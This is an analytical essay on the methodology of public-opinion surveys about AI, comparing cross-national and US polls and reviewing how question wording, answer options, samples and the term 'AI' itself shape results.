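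Harzing's results also suggest that the gap comes at least as much from Japan as from India. Her summary describes the Japanese as unusually reluctant to agree, but doesn't describe Indians as unusually willing. Response style can't fully explain India's answers to the Ipsos questions either. According to Stanford HAI, nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by only 2. A steady habit of agreeing would not raise one answer so much more than the other, so either Indians became more nervous or the people Ipsos reached had changed.

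Pollsters can't avoid the problem just by copying Pew. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. When Gallup asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose. One Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African counted ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, but was uneasy about job losses and feared that AI would kill people. Gallup therefore decided to ask a separate yes/no question about each emotion in a survey of more than 140 countries, run in partnership with Microsoft. This lets respondents report mixed feelings, though those who tend to agree with whatever they are asked can say yes to every question.

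### Whether the question means the same thing

Translation can itself create a gap between countries. One language's nearest word for "excited" may be closer to "thrilled" and another's closer to "interested", and fewer people are thrilled than interested. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the questionnaire from English and had other translators translate it back. This catches mistakes, but a word can translate back to the original English word and still be stronger than it. Giving everyone the questionnaire in English doesn't solve the problem. Harzing found that differences between countries shrank when people answered in English, so an English questionnaire may hide real differences.

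A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. To test for it, researchers usually describe a person's answer to each item on a scale like this:

answer = τ + λ × attitude + error

Here λ is how much the answer changes with the attitude, and τ is the expected answer from someone at the zero point of the attitude scale. Researchers first check that the same items belong together in each country (configural invariance), then that each item's λ is the same across countries (metric invariance), and then that each item's τ is too (scalar invariance). If only λ is equal, they can compare relationships, such as whether younger people like AI more in both countries. To compare averages, and so to rank countries, they need τ to be equal as well. For example, if a softer translation in one country raises τ from 3.0 to 3.6 on every item of a five-point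 scale, that country will average 0.6 points higher even if its people have the same attitudes.

Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) ran such a test on the AIAS-4, a four-item scale of attitudes to AI, with 511 people in Poland, 230 in the UK and 300 in the United States. Such tests are useful, but how well the scale works in those three countries is no evidence of how well it works in India, Japan or Indonesia, where the gaps are hardest to interpret.

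The test can also miss acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say. If every item on a scale favours AI, this habit raises all the answers together, and the result looks the same in the model as a better opinion of AI. Scales therefore need some items that are unfavourable to AI. The test also requires several items about the same attitude, so it doesn't work on Pew's single question, or on the Ipsos item on excitement taken alone.

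### The case of Indonesia

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 76% of Indonesians said they were excited by products using AI, while in the 2021 World Risk Poll, 8% said they would feel safe in a car without a driver. Both figures may be accurate, because the surveys asked about different things five years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Ipsos's online sample was also better off than the country as a whole, while the World Risk Poll included people without internet access. Finally, Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that they felt excited, whereas the World Risk Poll made them choose between feeling safe and not feeling safe.

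Two other surveys of Indonesians help to narrow this down.

| Survey | Object | Sample | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2021 | Car without a driver | National, including people offline | Safe or not | 8% safe |
| Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | AI in daily life | National, face to face | Excited, concerned or equally both | 14% mainly excited |
| Ipsos, late 2025 | Self-driving car | Online, more urban or affluent | Agree or disagree, with a middle option | +38 net safe |
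| Ipsos, 2026 | Products using AI | Online, more urban or affluent | Agree or not | 76% excited |

Whether a survey asks about self-driving cars or AI products can't alone explain the contrast, since Indonesians in the online samples were positive about both. It may still matter somewhat. Lau and Nugroho found that people asked about AI mostly think of chatbots, and a bad answer from a chatbot is much less frightening than a self-driving car making a mistake at 100 kilometres an hour.

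The survey year can't explain everything either. Pew asked about AI in general, well after ChatGPT came out, and only 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited, while 49% were equally excited and concerned. If everyone in both groups had agreed with Ipsos's statement that AI products made them excited, the total would be 63%, not far from Ipsos's 76%. Much of the gap between the two surveys could come from the answer format, and the different samples could account for the rest.

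Nobody can separate the effects of sample and question format using these four surveys, because both changed together. People in the two national samples chose between stated feelings, while people in the two online samples agreed or disagreed with a statement. To separate the effects, a pollster would have to put the Ipsos statements to a national sample, or Pew's question to an online panel.

### The gaps that remain and what might explain them

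Britain's caution about AI is hard to attribute to response style. If Britons were merely slow to agree, they would be below average on every statement. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that they are below the 32-country average on excitement (29% against 51%) and on trusting AI not to discriminate (38% against 55%), but above it on nervousness (62% against 50%) and on wanting companies to disclose their use of AI (85% against 80%). One would expect this pattern from people who are actually wary of AI.

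People in Britain also lean more towards worry than people in Japan in both surveys, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The share who are excited minus the share who are worried is 49 points lower in Britain than in Japan in the Ipsos data, and 14 points lower in Pew's. Pew's gap is smaller partly because more than half of the Japanese respondents chose its "equally" answer, which the subtraction leaves out.

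Americans are at least as worried about AI as Britons. Pew Research Center found that 52% were mainly concerned in June 2026, close to the 50% of a year earlier and up from 37% in 2021. Canada and Australia were not far behind in the 2025 survey, at 45% and 49%. People in some other rich countries were much less worried, with only 28% mainly concerned in Japan, 21% in Israel and 16% in South Korea. Israel also stands out among advanced economies for its trust in AI in the Melbourne/KPMG survey, which used a different question and kind of sample.

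India remains among the least worried countries after these corrections. Among people who gave Pew an answer, 26% in India were mainly concerned, about the same as in Israel and Japan. The corrected figures don't support the idea that Indians are exceptionally excited.

People may welcome AI where they expect to gain from it. Stanford HAI reports that in the 2025 Ipsos survey, 78% of people in China thought AI would save them time, compared with 56% on average, and that Americans were less likely than average to think it would improve their jobs. In a survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google, more than 60% of people in India, Japan and several other countries expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while about two thirds of Americans and Canadians expected the opposite. The survey asked people to choose between these two outcomes, and India and Japan were on the same side, as they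 were on Pew's question. But it is unclear how much expected gains explain acceptance of AI, because people who already like AI will tend to predict good things from it.

The evidence for trust in government is better, because the link with attitudes to AI also holds among individuals within a country. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than the mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of the mainly excited trusted it to do so, compared with 16% of the mainly concerned. Acquiescence is unlikely to have produced this link, because agreeing with everything would not make someone "mainly excited".

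The same pattern is looser when whole countries are compared. The correlation between the share of people who trust their country to regulate AI and the share who are mainly concerned about AI is about −0.5, so trust could account for about a quarter of the variation in concern. Australia and Canada are clear exceptions. About 65% of people there trust their country to regulate AI, but nearly half are mainly concerned about it. It is also unclear which causes which. Trust in regulators may reduce concern, or people who see little danger may think regulators have an easy job.

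People may not want to criticise their government to an interviewer at the door, so face-to-face surveys may overstate national levels of trust. This is a reason for caution about India, where 89% told Pew that they trusted their country to regulate AI. In Indonesia, however, the method made little difference, with trust at 74% in Pew's face-to-face interviews and, according to Stanford HAI, 76% in the online Ipsos survey. Few other Indonesian results were as similar across the two kinds of survey.

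Gillespie and colleagues also found that confidence in institutions and safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI, followed by expected benefits. Their model pooled 46,524 people from all the countries, but the predictors and the outcome came from the same questionnaire. People who give high ratings to everything would strengthen the link between them, so this finding adds less to Pew's result than the sample size suggests.

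Using AI at work is a weaker explanation. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, trust is higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, and so is regular use at work (72% of employees, compared with 49%). But the samples from emerging economies miss most of the people who don't use AI. Trust also fell in most of the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, even though the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to three quarters over the same period.

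## Polls of one public that give different majorities

In one 2026 poll, most Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, while in another, most said it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, while 13% gave no opinion. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey run with Bentley University, 39% said more harm, 9% said more good and 52% said equal amounts. Translation and national differences in how people answer can't explain this gap, because both polls surveyed people in the same country.

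### The middle option

Quinnipiac reports no "equal" answer, so people who think the good and harm are equal apparently had to pick a side or give no opinion. If that were the only difference between the polls, then to match Quinnipiac's figures, the 52% who chose Gallup's middle answer would have to split into 14 points for more harm, 25 for more good and 13 for no opinion.

The middle group could lean towards good even though the people who took a side in Gallup's poll chose harm by more than four to one. Most people who dislike AI may have said "more harm" straight away, leaving the middle full of people who like it with reservations. A nurse who uses AI to write up her notes but worries about her son's job prospects might say "equal" if the poll offers that answer and "more good" if it doesn't.

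The polls also used different samples, and Gallup asked about society in general while Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives. The difference in dates probably matters less, since in March Quinnipiac had found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

It isn't clear which poll is worse news for AI companies. A larger share of people expected harm in Quinnipiac's poll, but the share expecting harm exceeded the share expecting good by 30 points in Gallup's poll and by only 19 in Quinnipiac's.

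Other polls suggest that a middle option takes more from the favourable side than from the unfavourable one. Pew Research Center (2026) includes "equally concerned and excited" as an answer to its question about AI in daily life. In early May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, and the only other answer was "not sure". Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people about AI's effects on the economy and on themselves, and only the question about the economy had a middle option.

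| Poll | Subject | Favourable | Unfavourable | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Society in general | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | 37% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | The US economy | 17% | 41% | 22% |
| The Economist/YouGov, early May 2026 | Society in the long term | 25% | 51% | none |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Day-to-day life | 34% | 53% | none reported |
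| The Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | The respondent personally | 37% | 35% | none |

The favourable share is between 9% and 17% on the three questions with a middle option, and between 25% and 37% on the other three. The unfavourable share shows no such pattern. For example, a majority of Pew's respondents said they were mainly concerned, even though they could choose a middle option. With only six questions on five subjects, this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with how Gallup's middle group would have to split.

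### Too fast, and what people want done about it

The polls agree much more closely on whether AI is developing too fast. For AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full split of answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports answers from February. The last column below leaves out people who were unsure.

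| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported | 65% |

YouGov asked different questions in the two Economist/YouGov polls, which were three weeks apart. The first was "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?", with no "don't know" among the answers. The second was "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and 12% said they didn't know. The share who thought AI was moving too fast fell by 6 points overall, but rose from 71% to 74% among people who took a position. A reporter who checked the margins of error would conclude that the fall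 was real, because each poll has a published margin of 3.5 points, which makes the margin on the difference about 5 points. YouGov's article on the second poll mentions the 71% and calls the earlier question "similar", but doesn't mention the missing option.

The partisan gap also varies between polls. In the second Economist/YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's, the figures were 76% and 54%. Republicans may have moved towards President Trump, who had been arguing against a slowdown, but the two polls also used different wordings and samples.

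In AP-NORC's poll, 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, compared with 1% or 2% in the other polls. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar 6% among registered voters. AP-NORC and Fox News both asked about the United States in particular, which may have reminded some people of foreign competition. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% thought China was ahead in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was. This explanation is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

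Some questions about the pace of AI development don't measure approval. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. A software engineer who is delighted with this year's models could give the same answer.

People who think AI is moving too fast can also disagree about what to do about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

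A campaigner for a pause could use this question to report that 77% of Americans want to slow or stop AI development, and an AI company could use it to report that only 30% want to stop it. Both figures would be accurate, but neither would show that the most popular answer was to slow down.

Slowing down would probably also beat each of the other options in a head-to-head vote. People who want companies to go faster would presumably rather slow down than stop, so slowing would beat stopping by up to 70% to 30%. People who want to stop would presumably rather slow down than carry on, so slowing would beat anything faster by at least 77% to 23%. A politician looking for a position that most Americans could accept should therefore give more weight to the 47% who want to slow down than to either headline.

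Even the 30% doesn't measure support for a ban, because the option describes a halt that lasts only until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. Some who chose it may have imagined a few weeks of tests, and others a halt of many years.

The 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted companies to slow down or stop is higher than the 64% who told AP-NORC in the same month that AI was developing too fast. Unless the two polls measured different things, at least 13% of the public would have to think the pace is fine and still want companies to slow down or stop. One possible reason for the gap is that two of Quinnipiac's four options were restrictive, compared with one of AP-NORC's three. Another is that Quinnipiac also asked about threats to human survival, trust in the leaders of AI companies and the need for guardrails. Its release describes those answers before the ones on pace. If interviewers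 asked the questions in that order, people had just been thinking about what could go wrong.

### Questions that name a cost

Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so for them slower development is a benefit. The 86% therefore doesn't measure how many people would give up something they want in exchange for safety standards.

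Questions that mention a cost more people would mind, or that make people choose between caution and something else they value, get smaller majorities.

- Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a choice between developing AI slowly and getting it right, even if breakthroughs come later, and developing it quickly, even if companies make mistakes.
- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, who chose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
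- Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) sets strict regulation because of AI's risks against minimal regulation to promote innovation.
- Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports on 1,000 registered voters, who said whether it was riskier to regulate AI companies lightly or to regulate them so strictly that a country like China might take the lead.

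| Poll | What counts against caution | Caution | Speed or light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Staying ahead of China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Axios, 2025 | Later breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Innovation | 59% | 25% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China may take the lead | 43% | 33% |

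The Fox News and Napolitan News Service questions both mentioned China, so that alone can't explain the low figure in the last row. But Fox News gave staying ahead of China only as a reason to choose speed, without saying that caution might mean losing the race. Napolitan News Service included that possible loss in the case against strict regulation. It also let people say they weren't sure, and 23% did. Leaving them out gives 57% to 43%, a much smaller majority than 80% to 20%.

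Napolitan News Service found only a plurality for regulation, while another pollster found a majority, perhaps because Napolitan let people say they were unsure. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. When made to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Swartz reports that Republicans were more opposed to regulating AI than Democrats were. In the Napolitan News Service poll, however, more Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) thought light regulation was the bigger risk. That reversal may be sampling error, or some people may have been confused by a long question comparing two hypothetical risks.

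Being reminded of China seems to change some people's answers. America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, asked voters the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

Polls give very different impressions of how much Americans care about US leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, only 43% called it extremely or very important. Most of the difference comes from which answers the analysts counted as important. Another 34% told Pew that US leadership was somewhat important, for a total of 77%, and only 37% gave it 10 out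 of 10 in RAND's survey. Both results could easily come from the same public, in which around four in ten people care a great deal and another third care somewhat.

AP-NORC asked about several goals one at a time. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This shows which goal is more popular, but respondents didn't have to choose between them and could call every goal extremely important. Swartz found that most voters support both keeping America's lead and protecting safety at home, but when they have to pick one, most choose safety.

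Voters also agreed more on caution than on who should enforce it. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten wanted a careful approach to AI, but no single regulator had the support of even a third: 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

### What people think the question is about

In 2025, Ipsos and Pew polls of Americans seemed to contradict each other. In the Ipsos poll, 42% said that products and services using AI had "more benefits than drawbacks", while 41% said the reverse. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned.

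These results are compatible. Another 38% told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited. If most of them also think that AI products do more good than harm, they and the excited 10% could account for Ipsos's 42%, and the concerned 50% could account for its 41%.

The research firm Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, offers a different explanation. On 30 October 2025, it put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults matched to the census. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, and others of search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic. Among those who had thought only of how AI affects individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39%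 disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers entirely. The study can't establish that, because Second Raven grouped people by what they mentioned after answering, rather than randomly assigning them to think about themselves or about society. Their opinions could have come first. Someone who already dislikes AI and has to explain why will naturally bring up job losses, which sound like a better reason than a vague distaste. Second Raven also recommends AI interviews like its own as a remedy for misleading polls, so it has some interest in showing that ordinary questions fail.

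Second Raven also did not reproduce the Ipsos result it set out to explain. In its sample, 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed, compared with 42% and 41% in the Ipsos poll. With 500 people, sampling error can't plausibly account for a 21-point gap in disagreement, so the samples or the answer options must have differed in some important way.

Even if Second Raven is right about what influences people's answers, its explanation doesn't fully account for Pew's figures. If everyone in Second Raven's sample had answered like those who considered society, 31% would have been favourable and 39% unfavourable, still far from Pew's 10% and 50%. Pew's question also mentions "daily life", which should, if anything, make people think of their own use. The rest of the gap presumably comes from Pew's middle option and from asking about feelings instead of benefits.

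There is better evidence that people judge AI's effect on themselves more favourably than its effect on the country. In the Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, respondents were about evenly split on how AI would affect them personally (37% positive, 35% negative), but more of the same people expected its effect on the economy to be negative (41%) than positive (17%). Only the economy question had a middle option, but if the 22% who chose it had split equally between positive and negative, the result would still have been 52% negative and 28% positive. YouGov has found a similar pattern on many topics unrelated to AI, so some of this gap may just be people's usual optimism about their own lives.

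The balance of opinion also changes when a question names a particular use of AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. But more respondents expected harmful unintended outcomes from this use (69.5%) than valuable ones (51.7%), so at least 21% expected both.

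People are also less comfortable when AI does something with serious consequences for them. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that the 2,500 adults polled in March tended to be comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less so with AI driving their taxis, doing their taxes, handling their finances or making medical diagnoses. A poll that asks about "AI" leaves people to decide whether they are judging a spellchecker or a driverless taxi. If most of them picture ChatGPT, the results are weak evidence of what they think about autonomous AI.

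Polls on the dangers of autonomous AI conflict just as much. CBS News found in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the same month, Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about autonomous AI agents harming humanity or about humans using AI to do so. The agents were chosen by 33% and the humans by 52%. Many of the 52% may also worry about autonomous agents, but Quinnipiac recorded only the larger worry.

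Quinnipiac also reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. A few months earlier, YouGov wrote that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat. Its evidence was that 50% disagreed, and 22% agreed, with the statement "If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, then everyone on earth will die". But someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% should disagree with that statement and still be very concerned. YouGov's question measures how many people are nearly certain of disaster, while Quinnipiac's also counts anyone worried that it is possible. Neither measures how likely the public thinks a catastrophe is.

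### What holds, and what the comparisons can't show

Some findings are similar despite nearly all of these differences. When pollsters ask about AI's effect on society, the economy or the country, more people usually answer negatively than positively. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 42% expected a negative effect on the country and 17% expected a positive one. The Napolitan News Service poll is an exception: 39% of voters said that AI programs like ChatGPT were good for America, and 39% said that AI was bad for it. In every poll here that asked whether AI is moving too fast, about 60% or more said yes and fewer than 10% said it was moving too slowly. More people also choose caution than speed, even when the pollster says that caution might let China take the lead.

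The direction of these findings is much more certain than their size. The lead for caution is 77 points in one poll and 10 in another. Polls can also all err in the same direction, for example if people with strong feelings about AI are more willing to take surveys about it.

As with the surveys of Indonesians, comparing these polls can't show how much each difference matters. The Gallup and Quinnipiac polls differ in their middle option, subject, sample and date, and any of these could contribute to the 14-point gap between them. Hypothetically, offering a middle answer might lower the share who say "more harm" by 20 points while asking about society raises it by 6. The gap would be the same if the middle answer lowered the share by 14 points and nothing else had any effect.

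Even the two Economist/YouGov polls, taken three weeks apart, don't isolate the effect of offering a "don't know". The wording of the question and the questions before it also changed. In early May it followed a question about affirmative action, and in the later poll it followed one comparing AI's ability to think with that of humans.

Differences in method can also cancel out and make polls seem to agree. Pew found that 63% of respondents answered "too fast", and AP-NORC found 64%. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC reported almost nobody without a view. Among people who took a position, the figures are 75% for Pew and 65% for AP-NORC. To learn how much the "not sure" option matters, a pollster would have to offer it to only a random half of one sample.

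## Experiments that change only the question's wording

In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment comparing Americans' answers to two wordings of a question about speeches against democracy. A random half of his sample was asked whether the United States should "allow" such speeches, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so both figures describe support for the same policy.

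In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to one of two versions of a question. The two groups then have roughly the same mix of ages, parties and temperaments, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Everyone also answers in the same week and after the same earlier questions, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. Researchers can't attribute the gap between Gallup's and Quinnipiac's polls on whether AI does more harm than good to wording alone.

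Random assignment works even in an opt-in panel. The volunteers may like AI more than the public does, but the two halves should like it about equally. The pollster still has to assume that people outside the panel would react to the wording in the same way.

A split-ballot experiment can't show which version is right. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that researchers can check some factual answers against outside records but have no such records for opinions. Rugg's two wordings produced different results, but his experiment couldn't show whether 54% or 75% was closer to what Americans really thought.

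### How large a difference chance can produce

Two random halves never match perfectly. If shares p₁ and p₂ support a policy in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the 95% margin on the difference between them is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

When a sample of 1,000 is split into halves and support is near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is 6.1 points, compared with 3.0 points for the whole sample's figure. The margin doubles because each half has fewer people and both halves contribute errors. A gap of 21 points like Rugg's is far outside the 6.1-point margin, but a gap of 3 points could easily be chance.

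### Forbidding and not allowing

Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. Frankovic adds that the word "allow" may suggest approval, and that people without strong views may endorse neither option. Someone who dislikes such speeches but doesn't want the police to break them up might say no to both questions.

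Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) reports that Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976 and found a gap each time, although Americans had become much more tolerant of the speeches. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in ten countries, but it doesn't appear on every subject. In a 1989 American survey about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it.

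If the effect carries over to AI, fewer people will say yes when a poll asks whether a city should forbid driverless taxis than will say no when it asks whether the city should allow them. A campaigner against the taxis could therefore report more opposition by asking the second question.

### Changing the answers on offer

Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of changing the answers offered. They asked people whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. When the question didn't mention having no view, 6.8% said they didn't know. When it offered not having enough information as an answer, 29.0% chose that.

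Kalton and Schuman report that when people without a view were left out, the split among the others usually stayed much the same. The two Economist/YouGov polls on the pace of AI fit this pattern. Kalton and Schuman also report that "don't know" answers increased much less for a very familiar topic and much more for an unfamiliar one. The licensing of AI agents would be unfamiliar to most people.

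Middle options have a less predictable effect on the balance of opinion. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 points but drew proportionally from both sides, so the balance stayed the same. In another set of experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, the balance changed in two cases out of three. In the polls on AI, a middle option seemed to draw disproportionately from the favourable side.

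Agree/disagree statements can produce a majority for either side of an argument, depending on which side the statement takes. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and 59.6% did. They asked others whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Only 43.2% disagreed, so as many as 57% agreed.

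### Adding words to the question

Wording changes that keep the same answer options tend to matter less. Adding "or oppose" to a question that asks whether people favour something makes little difference, and Schuman and Presser found no difference between asking about "abortion" and about "ending a pregnancy".

A loaded word can change answers in some countries but not in others. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans said they would allow a speech against churches and religion, but 71.7% did when asked about allowing the speaker "the freedom" to make it. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this experiment with probability samples totalling 23,370 people in eleven countries. The added words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. Silber and colleagues conclude that the word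 has an effect where people especially prize freedom, which they judged partly from national anthems. Whatever the reason, even a perfectly translated question in a survey such as the World Risk Poll can influence answers in one country and not in another.

Researchers have also added an argument against a policy to the question, which is the closest these experiments come to naming a drawback. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, report on 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. In five of them, interviewers asked some people whether they favoured requiring a police permit to buy a gun, and asked others the same question with the added alternative that such a law would interfere too much with gun owners' rights. The added argument moved answers by 1 to 8 points. In four similar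 experiments on compulsory union membership, it moved answers by 6 to 12 points.

These shifts are much smaller than the spread between the polls that ask people to weigh caution on AI against some drawback, so the drawbacks alone probably don't explain that spread. But Americans had heard the arguments about guns many times, and a warning about losing an AI race to China may be newer to them. Kalton and Schuman also note that stating an alternative can bring in a new issue, so that people are no longer answering the same question.

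The table sorts the changes by the size of their effect. Most of the ranges come from Krosnick and Schuman's experiments. The first two rows and the last come from the work by Schuman and Presser and others described above.

| Change to the question | Shift in answers |
|---|---|
| "Ending a pregnancy" instead of "abortion" | none found |
| Adding "or oppose" | small |
| Adding a counterargument | 1 to 12 points |
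| Reversing or rearranging the answers | 7 to 13 points |
| "Forbid" instead of "not allow" | 11 to 19 points |
| Offering a middle answer | 12 to 20 points |
| Agree/disagree instead of a choice between two views | 12 to 24 points |
| Offering "don't know" | 20 to 25 points |

These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary wording change, because researchers mostly tested changes they expected to matter. Frankovic, who ran surveys for CBS News, writes that double-digit differences are the exception. The shifts also differ in kind, since a "don't know" option can move 25% of people without changing which side is ahead, while swapping "forbid" for "not allow" can turn a minority into a majority.

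### Names for the technology

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2019). They showed each person one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten listed applications used that technology.

The term changed the answers for nine of the ten applications, the exception being social robots. In GovAI's analysis, the effects were strongest for industrial robots and Google Search, and much weaker for driverless vehicles and drones that need no human controller. People who saw "automation" picked about one more application than people who saw "AI", after allowing for how long they spent on the survey.

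The choice of term therefore matters more in a broad question than in a specific one. Someone asked whether the government should regulate "automation" may think of factory machines, while someone asked about "AI" may not. They are more likely to have the same thing in mind if the question is about driverless cars.

In a second experiment on the same sample, respondents said how far they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. The choice of term made no detectable difference. The average answers for "AI" and "robots" differed by 0.09 of a step on the scale from "totally disagree" to "totally agree". The 95% interval reaches only to about 0.19 of a step, which rules out a large effect.

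This statement is very easy to accept, because a person can think AI is very good or very dangerous and still agree that it needs careful management. GovAI found that 83% agreed, whichever term they saw. Opinion still shifted over time, even though the wording had no effect. When GovAI asked about AI again in 2023, the share agreeing had risen to 91%, and the share who "totally" agreed from 52% to 71%.

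A system's name affects people's judgments more when the system makes decisions about somebody. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with English speakers, mostly in Britain, recruited through the Prolific panel. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. "Artificial intelligence" received higher ratings for capability and human likeness than most of the other terms.

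In the second, 622 people read about a man called Chris, whose employer uses a system that decides "autonomously without human intervention". Depending on the version, the system either assigns him a machine part to check in a factory or evaluates his work in a call centre by analysing the content and tone of his calls. Participants saw the system described as an algorithm, an automated system, artificial intelligence, a computer program, a robot or a sophisticated statistical model. Another group read about a human manager.

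People trusted the system more when the story called it an "algorithm", a "sophisticated statistical model" or a "robot" than when the story called it "artificial intelligence". They also thought the decision was fairer with the first two terms than with "artificial intelligence". So the name "artificial intelligence" didn't make people more comfortable with letting the system decide, even though people in the first experiment credited "artificial intelligence" with more ability than most of the other terms.

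No term was rated best for every task, however. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings of any term for evaluating calls and the least favourable for assigning repairs. Perhaps people find statistics reassuringly impartial for reviewing performance but excessive for choosing which machine to check.

The name made no detectable difference to two other measures. One was a seven-question scale of procedural justice, which covers matters such as whether the procedure was free of bias. Langer and colleagues suggest that a word may raise some answers and lower others, so that its effects cancel out in an average. If so, opinion polls are more vulnerable to wording effects than academic scales, because polls often rely on a single question. The other measure, in the first experiment, was people's ratings of the system's ability compared with a human's at thirteen tasks.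 Asking for that comparison may have led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

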